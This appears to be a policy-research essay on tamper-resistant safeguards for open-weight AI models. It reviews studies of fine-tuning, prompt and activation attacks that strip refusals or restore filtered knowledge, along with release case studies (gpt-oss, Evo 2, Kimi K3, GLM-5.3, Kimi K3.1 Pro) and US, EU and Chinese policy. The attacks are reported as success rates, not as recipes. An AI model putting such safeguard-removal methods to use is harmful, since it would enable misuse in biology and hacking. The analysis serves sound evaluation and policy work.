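These figures favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the attack on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. With ten variants chosen in advance, the attack still succeeded on 70% of requests against SEAM, but on only 15% against TAR.

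TAR looks fairly strong here, apart from the damage to general knowledge. But in a separate experiment with the same base model and set of requests, Kuo and colleagues found that this type of attack succeeded 83% of the time against TAR, compared with 99% against a model with no added safeguard. Differences in how each copy was trained and attacked may explain the gap between the two experiments, but 26% is not a reliable measure of the protection TAR provides.

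Kuo and colleagues also trained models against the attack itself. On a model without other safeguards, this cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 65%. Combining this training with TAR left the attack's success rate at 67% and reduced that of ordinary fine-tuning to 43%, the lowest in their comparison. The defenses can evidently improve, but no combination came close to restoring the level of safety before the attack.

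*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, extends the finding to different models. It covers Qwen3.5-9B; SafeLM, a smaller model with safety built into its initial training; and a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard. Tampering through prompts or the models' internal activity, which required no training, substantially increased the rate of harmful answers. The study recommends that developers test models against tampering through prompts, internal activity and weights before publishing them.

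These results show that the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands is an incomplete measure of its protection. A safeguard could withstand 10,000 steps and still offer little protection against someone who never fine-tunes the model. However, attacks without fine-tuning can only draw on knowledge the model already has. They are therefore a greater problem for refusal training, and for attempts to remove knowledge that leave it in place, than for filtering the training data.

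### Why developers' tests overstate resistance

A developer can test only some of the attacks that a user might try. Recall that τ(θ; A) is the number of steps that attack A needs to make the released weights θ dangerous. If T is the set of attacks the developer tested and F is the set of all feasible attacks, then

min over A in T of τ(θ; A) ≥ min over A in F of τ(θ; A).

If tests measure danger accurately, they can overestimate a model's resistance to tampering but not underestimate it, because each additional attack either leaves the estimate unchanged or lowers it. Claims of tamper resistance will therefore tend to shrink under further testing, even if every developer is careful and honest.

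A safeguard can also pass a test by chance. Suppose an attack works in one run out of five. A developer who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, and may then report that the model resists it. An attacker needs only one success, and has a roughly 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one in ten runs.

The mix of attacks also made TAR's average look better. Qi et al. point out that 20 of the 28 biology attacks in the preprint were variations of one method on one dataset, while the two attacks that defeated the safeguard made up only a fourteenth of the average.

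The defender also decides what goes into T. Tamirisa and colleagues added attacks to their tests as they found ones that broke earlier versions of TAR. This is sensible engineering, but it fits the final safeguard to the attacks its developers had thought of. An outside attacker can study the published method and look for what they missed. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defenses and found that developers usually tested against fixed attacks that took no account of the defense. Attacks designed with the defenses in mind defeated every defense the researchers tried them on. They conclude that current methods "mainly stop the attacks they were designed against".

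For years, security researchers published ways to protect image-recognition systems from deliberately altered pictures, and others broke many of those defenses by adapting their attacks slightly. Qi et al. hoped that work on open-weight safeguards would avoid this pattern, but the record so far isn't encouraging. Hossain and colleagues, citing a review by Casper and colleagues, note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred.

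Multiple-choice tests may also measure the wrong thing. A low score can mean that a model lacks knowledge or that it has become bad at choosing a letter, as the first TAR model apparently had. Real misuse would involve long answers, follow-up questions and practical help, which these tests don't measure directly.

Critics' tests can also overstate the risk. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting how much ability a model could lose in an attack, one attack made Qwen3-8B score as highly harmful but cut its general knowledge score from 59% to 18%, which would leave it of little use to a criminal. A harmful answer from an 8-billion-parameter model also doesn't show that the model could help someone do something they couldn't do with a search engine.

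Most of these tests used small models, though, which is a reason for caution about larger ones. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared Llama and Qwen models with and without their safeguards, from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference in dangerous capability between the two versions grew with model size. A safeguard failure that may do little harm in a small model could therefore be serious in a much larger one.

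### What imperfect protection is worth

Defenders of this research reply that a safeguard can be useful without lasting forever, because some people will give up if misuse becomes slower, more expensive or more difficult. Qi et al. accept that TAR and RepNoise may raise costs for some attackers, and think that protection against weaker threats can be worth having if developers describe it accurately. They compare such descriptions to the ratings of burglary-resistant safes. Buyers of a safe with a TL-15 rating know that it is rated to withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for only 15 minutes.

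The comparison with safes is useful for writing honest claims, but delay protects an AI model less. Fifteen minutes can be enough for a guard or the police to reach a safe, whereas someone who downloads a model can work on it in private for as long as they like.

There is some evidence that modest protection is useful. Hossain and colleagues tested two defenses against a deliberately weakened attack, with no more than 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. After they tuned its settings, a defense called Booster reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either defense got the score below 0.82. Defenses like these could help a company that accidentally includes some bad data when it adapts a model, and might stop a casual abuser, but they would hardly slow down a determined one.

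The argument based on the resources needed to remove safeguards also assumes that each attacker must remove them, which stops being true once one group shares a modified model. For safeguards added after training, the independent results provide much stronger support for the claim that they reduce accidents and casual misuse than for the claim that they protect against terrorists or criminal organizations.

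Among those safeguards, TAR has done best in the independent comparisons, but its results were inconsistent and it greatly reduced models' general ability. Pretraining data filtering has the strongest results overall. O'Brien and colleagues reported that it withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, far more than outside testers have found for other methods.

But that figure comes from the developers' own tests, and none of the critical studies described here tested the developers' models. Filtering has proved weak in a neighboring field. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences trained without viruses that infect humans, quickly regained much of the missing ability after fine-tuning on a small set of related viruses. Language models learn from text and may behave differently. Until outsiders have attacked large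 filtered language models as persistently as they attacked TAR, the figure of 10,000 steps is best treated as an upper estimate of the models' resistance to fine-tuning.

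## Have developers released models because of such claims?

Developers have published models with safety claims, but the public record doesn't show that any such claim determined whether they released the weights. OpenAI came closest to saying so in 2025, when it named safety tests among its reasons for publishing gpt-oss. Those tests supported a claim that the model was too weak to be very dangerous, even with its safeguards removed. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro for open release, but three months earlier it had published the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, without such a reduction.

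### Evo 2: a genome model trained without human viruses

Evo 2 predicts the letters of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts words, and biologists can use it to study genes or design new sequences. The Arc Institute, a research non-profit, led its development and published it in February 2025. To make misuse harder, the developers excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

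The developers also tested the model, as published, on such viruses. It was very poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses that infect humans, and the developers reported this as evidence that its knowledge was limited. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) then examined how much of the missing ability fine-tuning could restore.

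The filter held up better when the attacker's data was less closely related to the viruses in the test. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on related species, which took less than an hour on one high-end processor, the model predicted the genome of a species it had never seen about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. When the test viruses belonged to a different genus (the next grouping up from species) than the fine-tuning data, 1,000 steps improved the predictions by about 20% in one virus family but still left them worse than those for harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

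Wei and colleagues also repeated the mutation test that the developers had cited. Its score is a correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. About 29 processor-hours of fine-tuning raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. Analyzing the unmodified model's internal activity gave 0.159, so the developers' low score reflected their way of testing as much as what the model had learned.

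A correlation of 0.16 is still weak, and Wei and colleagues don't consider Evo 2 a real-world threat in its present form. They tested a single model and claim only that filtering is insufficient as a sole defense.

It is unclear whether the filter led to the release. Wei and colleagues describe such filtering as a way to balance the risk of misuse against the benefits of publishing weights, so it was evidently part of the plan. But the developers had also left the same viruses out of the first Evo model's data, so there is no case of them releasing, or refusing to release, an unfiltered Evo model to compare. Meta published ESM 2 without such a filter. Biologists often publish their models so that others can check and build on them, and the Arc Institute may well have published this one even without the filter.

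### gpt-oss: attacking the model before publishing it

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. It had trained them to refuse harmful requests and used filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove hazardous material, especially on biology, from the training data. It had also roughly halved the data from several biology-related collections.

OpenAI tested what the larger model could do without its refusals, rather than relying on them to survive. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using the same training system it uses for its own products. The researchers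 assumed an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. That attacker is far stronger than those in most tests of tamper-resistant safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company tested whether such an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, a threshold in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the threshold. Gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two scored about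 the same. Gpt-oss scored below o3 on every hacking test and, without hints, failed every task in a set of simulated computer networks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

The company also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the version OpenAI planned to publish. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss generally scored highest, but Wallace and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned its rivals, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. They judged the marginal risk, meaning the risk the release would add to that from existing models, to be small. They write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

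This is the most direct statement by any of these developers that safety evidence affected a decision to publish. But the evidence concerned the model's ability after its refusals were removed, so belief in the refusals can't have justified the release. The reduced biology data did little to justify it either, since the closed model o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not reduced this data, performed about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests once its refusals were removed. Wallace and colleagues concede that an attacker might gain more by training gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, which they did not try.

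The second question also had a gap, because it concerned only biology. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later published hacking scores for several models. On a test called Cybench, gpt-oss scored 49.5, compared with 35.5 for DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open-weight model when gpt-oss was released, and 73.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On another test, CVE-Bench, the three models scored 42.2, 36.0 and 65.6, respectively. So gpt-oss may have advanced what open-weight models could do in hacking, even though it remained well below OpenAI's threshold for danger.

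Developers can justify a release by a model's weakness only while their models are weak. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could eventually reach that level. They write that continued safe releases will probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model toward certain tasks, and cite the TAR paper as an example. OpenAI's researchers therefore expected to need tamper-resistant safeguards for a future release, although they had not relied on them for gpt-oss.

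### Kimi K3: published without a cut

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, through its own service on July 16, 2026, and promised to release the weights by July 27. On July 23, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The two institutes found that K3 was well behind the leading American models. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average as 76%. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, scored 24%. The most serious result is running the model's own code on the target, which K3 did in none of the 41 tasks and the leading models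 did in 20 on average.

In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found the strongest closed models ahead, but noted that K3 had begun to solve tasks on a test where every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

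K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations in the institutes' tests. Moonshot had not removed hacking data the way it later did for K3.1 Pro, and The Decoder suggests K3's weakness at these tasks may be a side effect of distillation from other models. If so, K3 was less dangerous than its competitors because of how Moonshot built it, and training the next version differently could remove that protection.

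Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights as promised, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. It had a practical reason to do so. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity so quickly that the company stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the launch. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so its use can grow faster than Moonshot's capacity would allow. The license requires some of those companies to meet commercial obligations, which suggests that Moonshot was considering revenue as well as wider use.

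A company can publish one of the most capable open-weight models in the world without claiming that it resists misuse, as Moonshot did with K3. Moonshot announced the publication date before the institutes released their findings, and kept to it although K3's safeguards had done nothing to prevent hacking.

### GLM-5.3: a two-week delay

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to get better at finding vulnerabilities by having it practice in controlled environments. The company presented this skill mainly as a benefit for people who defend computer systems.

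According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai announced systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that the company initially limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. The table shows which of these protections could still work after the model is published.

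| Protection | Where it operates | What happens once someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of risky requests | The service that hosts the model | It is absent unless the user chooses to install a filter |
| Monitoring of the model's work | The service that hosts the model | Z.ai can't see what the model does |
| Access limited to partners and verified users | Z.ai's accounts | Anyone with the files can use the model |
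| Training to reject malicious tasks | The weights | It remains, but a user can tamper with it |
| Two-week delay | The period before publication | It has already ended |

The refusal training was the only safeguard that could be released with the weights, and very little tampering is needed to remove it. The delay may still have been useful, because security partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own software before everyone else had it. But two weeks is not long to find flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes.

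Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's approach as temporary guardrails, in contrast to OpenAI and Anthropic, which require users to register for access to their most capable hacking models. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open release. Concordia AI had co-written a risk framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, so the researcher was not disinterested.

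In September, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in simulated misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but did not work against Claude, Anthropic's own model, with its protections in place. They conclude that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, that Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards, and that it significantly increases what malicious users can do, though they acknowledge that it can also help defenders.

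Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The comparison also favors Claude because Anthropic hosts it. But Anthropic isn't the only source for the claim about capability. CAISI had published its own assessment on September 17, which, according to Fasano and colleagues, described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability.

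Blanco also reports an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out in October that no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or so since its release. Lambert takes this as a reason to doubt calls for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is reasonable evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence of safety, because attackers rarely disclose their tools, victims may be unable to tell which model wrote an exploit, and major attacks can take longer than a month to prepare or discover.

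Z.ai had not finished the security checks when it announced how long it would delay releasing the weights. A company still undecided about whether to release them would more likely have waited for the results. The checks seem to have affected when the weights came out more than whether they did, though they may also have changed the safeguards.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a smaller dose of hacking data

Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to release its weights on November 4. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training that improves a model's skills and behavior. During that work, Moonshot noticed the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws.

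*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did next. The company traced the improvement to security-related material in the general data used midway through training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. For the open release, Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages but kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, and counted a task as solved if the model ran its own code on the target within three attempts.

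*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also includes scores for K3 and for a competing open-weight model from DeepSeek. All the figures come from Moonshot's test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, published in July | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Developers rarely publish a comparison with and without the removal, so this one is valuable. The removal clearly had an effect, as the share of tasks that the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. But the further training had raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal reversed only 9.5 of them, about a sixth, so the model Moonshot published was still much better at hacking than the one it had published three months earlier.

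The small effect is not surprising, because general programming skill helps with finding and exploiting flaws, and Moonshot kept the programming tasks. Moonshot also started from K3, which had already learned whatever its original training data contained about security. This differs from filtering pretraining data, so the resistance to fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues found is not evidence of how K3.1 Pro would perform.

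Neither Maier nor the news reports by Constantin and AsiaOne (*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026) describe Moonshot testing whether fine-tuning could restore the missing 9.5 points. They describe a comparison of two versions that no one had tampered with. The reported figures therefore support a claim that the removal made the released model somewhat less capable, but not a claim of tamper resistance. Fully restoring the capability would raise the score only from 81.0% to about 90.5%, so an attacker might not think it worth the trouble.

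The model also had refusal training. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found that its refusals worked against direct requests but were easy to bypass (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026).

Moonshot justified the release by saying that it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open-weight models let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Maier calls the argument serious and openly made, but points out that outsiders can't check a comparison based on Moonshot's internal test.

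A deeper problem with using public closed models as the standard is that their hosts' controls may leave an attacker with much less help than the models' scores suggest. An open-weight model with a slightly lower score could be more useful to that attacker. The standard also rises whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model. The gap of four to seven months in hacking that the UK AI Security Institute reported had been six to ten months through most of 2025, and a promise to stay three months behind would allow it to shrink further. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that a series of releases could together take open-weight models to a dangerous level even if each added little.

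Moonshot's figure for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is a better defense. If the test is accurate, anyone could already obtain an open-weight model slightly better at exploiting flaws than K3.1 Pro, so the release added little in that respect. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than the DeepSeek model. A modest cut in ability can therefore keep a new model from exceeding what people can already download, at least until someone restores the lost ability.

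### Did the safety claims decide anything?

Nobody can directly observe whether a developer would have kept its weights private without a safeguard, but the same companies' other releases are a guide. Moonshot had published K3 without removing its hacking data. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with a mixed record on safeguards and security. Both companies normally published their weights, and they didn't need a new safeguard to start doing so.

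The developers also had strong commercial reasons to keep publishing their best models. K3 attracted more users than Moonshot could serve. KrASIA reported that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 2,000% between their listing in January and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention for approaching the leading American models.

Closed developers have reasons besides misuse to keep their weights private. A rival could copy a published model, improve it and sell access at a lower price, and the developer would lose much of what it had paid to create. Even a perfect safeguard against biological or hacking misuse would not prevent this. Even Moonshot, which publishes its weights, put commercial conditions on companies that offer K3 as a service.

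Safeguard claims are therefore unlikely to induce releases by companies that publish nearly everything or by companies that would publish nothing for business reasons. They are more likely to do so where a developer would benefit from publishing a model but considers it too dangerous. OpenAI in 2025 fits this description better than the Chinese companies do. It sold closed models, was willing to publish a weaker one, and had a formal threshold that could in principle have stopped the release. A bad test result would plausibly have prevented or postponed the release of gpt-oss. But gpt-oss passed because its capabilities were limited, so it is at most an example of safety testing leading to a release, not of a safeguard doing so.

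K3.1 Pro is the most interesting case because Moonshot had trained a version with more hacking ability but published the version with some of that ability removed. If Moonshot would otherwise have published the stronger version, its safety work slightly reduced the spread of hacking ability. If it would otherwise have published nothing, the same work led to the release of a model that solved 81% of the exploit tasks. The known facts fit both possibilities. I think the first is more likely given Moonshot's record, though a skeptic of open release might favor the second.

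Moonshot's stated rule could help settle the matter. If a closed model that has been public for three months scores above 90.5% on the same test, the stronger version of K3.1 Pro would also have stayed behind it, and the rule did not require the removal. If the best such model scores between 81.0% and 90.5%, only the reduced version qualifies, so the removal allowed Moonshot to publish without breaking its rule, though the company could instead have broken or changed the rule.

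Moonshot may also have reduced the model's hacking ability to avoid trouble with governments, whether or not it thought the reduction made the model safe to publish. China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week before the announcement, and the White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

### What would show an induced release?

A company's explanation after a release is weak evidence by itself, because a developer that has just published a powerful model has good reason to emphasize its safety work and less reason to discuss market share. Evidence of a changed decision would be more convincing, such as internal records showing that a company refused to publish a model because of a specific danger, then added a safeguard, tested it, and reversed the refusal because of the result. The dates also matter, since a safety report written after the company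 had decided to publish can't have been the reason for that decision.

Developers could also make it easier to tell whether safeguards lead to releases by publicly committing in advance not to publish a model that exceeds a certain score on a dangerous task unless its safeguards keep the score below that level after a specified amount of tampering. If one model fails and remains closed, and a later model of similar commercial value passes and is published, the safeguard probably led to the release. OpenAI's High threshold resembles the first half of such a rule. Z.ai's delay does not, because the company announced a waiting period without naming a result that would prevent publication.

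Researchers could also look for a pattern across companies. One sign that a tamper-resistant safeguard had influenced releases would be a developer that had always kept its best models closed but began publishing versions almost as capable soon after adopting the safeguard. Researchers would need to compare that developer with similar ones that had not adopted a safeguard, because competition could push all of them to publish at the same time. The evidence would be stronger if the developer kept the complete model closed and published only the version with the dangerous ability removed, especially if it had previously published neither.

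The next case to examine may arise if OpenAI considers releasing the weights of a model that reaches High capability when an attacker fine-tunes it without safeguards. The company could not justify publishing the weights as it did for gpt-oss. It would have to keep them private, accept a risk that its own policy treats as serious, or rely on a claim that the safeguards survive tampering.

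## Do laws and policy proposals tie wider release to safeguards?

The EU, California and China have no rule in force that lets a developer publish a more capable model because its safeguards resist tampering. The EU comes closest because its code for the most capable models calls for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. In the United States, several proposals from 2026 would make release depend on safety tests, and two would reward developers for publishing models that pass. But the White House left American open-weight models out of its voluntary testing plan.

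In July 2024, NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reported that there was too little evidence to justify restricting powerful models with widely available weights. It did not rule out restrictions later, and it recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before anyone publishes their weights. Much of the argument in 2026 has been about those criteria and who should run the tests.

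### Safeguards as a condition of release

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of its paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Even after publishing the weights, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce its systemic risks.

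Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, signatories commit to safeguards that can withstand deliberate attacks, such as fine-tuning, and to taking their release strategy into account. A safeguard that is adequate for a closed model may therefore be inadequate for an open-weight one. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance, and they usually have to bring in independent evaluators.

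The code doesn't specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand. The developer proposes an answer, and the EU's AI Office can dispute it. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin imposing fines in August 2026. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Good evidence of tamper resistance should therefore reduce the developer's legal risk from an open release, even though the EU doesn't issue licenses to publish models.

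The most detailed American bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July with four colleagues. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to committee on July 23. The bill covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and it gives releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in deployment that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold access to a closed model would have to report the results of that assessment by the day it published the weights, but it wouldn't need anyone's approval to publish them.

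Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A safeguard helps a model pass by lowering the risk, but a very useful model could pass with a weaker safeguard than a less useful one.

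The bill links safeguards to release most clearly in its emergency powers. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and could make the restriction depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. For example, an order might forbid a company to publish weights until it added a particular protection. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting the restriction, so adding the safeguard could allow the release. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone.

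Developers might also dispute what counts as a catastrophic risk. The definition covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", and excludes information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). When OpenAI assessed the marginal risk of gpt-oss, it compared the model with rival open-weight models. A developer could not use that comparison to claim the exclusion, because the rivals are foundation models too. It might still argue that help from a model anyone can download is publicly available. Regulators or courts would have to settle this, and their decision could determine whether each new open-weight model makes the next one easier to justify.

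*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks led by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the government block certain advanced models it judges unsafe. Developers could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published the bill's text by mid-September, so its treatment of open weights was unknown. They also still disagreed about who should test the models.

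Several other proposals would require testing of advanced models in general. OpenAI asked Congress to require evaluations before deployment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for an independent review to decide whether each frontier model is safe to release. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would make developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations join a federal evaluation program and hand over their weights on request. With the weights, evaluators could try fine-tuning a model themselves, which testing through the developer's service may not allow.

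On July 27, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for risks in hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably behaves as its developers intend). He also thinks testing should be global, with China taking part.

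Amodei wants tests to establish whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce that risk. He cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on models with removable modules as a promising way to do so. Under his proposal, such a safeguard could help a model pass the tests and make it easier to release. But he doesn't specify whether testers should tamper with the model first. If they tested only the version the developer planned to publish, a model could pass even though users could easily restore the missing capability.

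Other proposals, including the one by Özcan and colleagues, would widen access in stages. SmarterX reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, proposes starting with monitored access through a developer's service and moving toward full publication only as the evidence allows. Monitored use can reveal many problems while the developer can still fix them, but it reveals much less about tampering because users don't have the weights.

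### Safeguards as a reason to publish more

Hedlin wants the US government to pay for safer open-weight models. The government would set performance and safety criteria in advance, then pay American developers only when they delivered a model that met those criteria. Hedlin also wants federal agencies to favor secure, capable American open-weight models for work that benefits from customizing a model and running it in-house. Closed developers could also sell open-weight developers the right to train on the outputs of closed models.

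Safeguards are central to Hedlin's case for releasing more models. Hedlin argues that the United States is well placed to develop protections that users cannot easily remove, and that American releases would then spread these protections worldwide. The United States could also share its methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. If both countries had leading open-weight models, Hedlin expects they could more easily agree on common standards, since each would be giving up something comparable.

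This plan would probably lead to releases that would not otherwise happen, because some open-weight developers have trouble raising money and the payments would be large. If the new models mostly replaced Chinese models that have weaker safeguards, misuse might become harder. If they were more capable than anything already available, the effect on misuse would depend on whether the safety criteria measured how well safeguards withstand tampering.

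*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes offering developers legal protection instead. Leading closed developers want assurance that they can cooperate on security threats without breaking antitrust law, and *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to provide it. Under the institute's plan, companies that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models passed independent risk evaluations.

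Of all these proposals, this one would tie release most tightly to a test result. The institute observes that leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, so a model published under the plan would very likely have stayed closed without it. A published schedule would put pressure on evaluators to approve models on time. But a company that wanted the antitrust protection without handing its model to competitors might welcome a failed test.

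### Rules that do not depend on safeguards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they release a new one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report on how they applied it. The law doesn't require any particular safeguard or official approval of a release. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer with a good safeguard can therefore describe it in the report, but gains no additional right to release the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53 among the state laws that the FRONTIER Act is meant to override.

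Under the White House plan, publishing a model's weights can spare it from review. President Trump signed an order in June that gives the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. On August 4, officials showed companies a framework for testing them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the reviews would be voluntary and exclude open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), developers would submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. The White House had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check its criteria.

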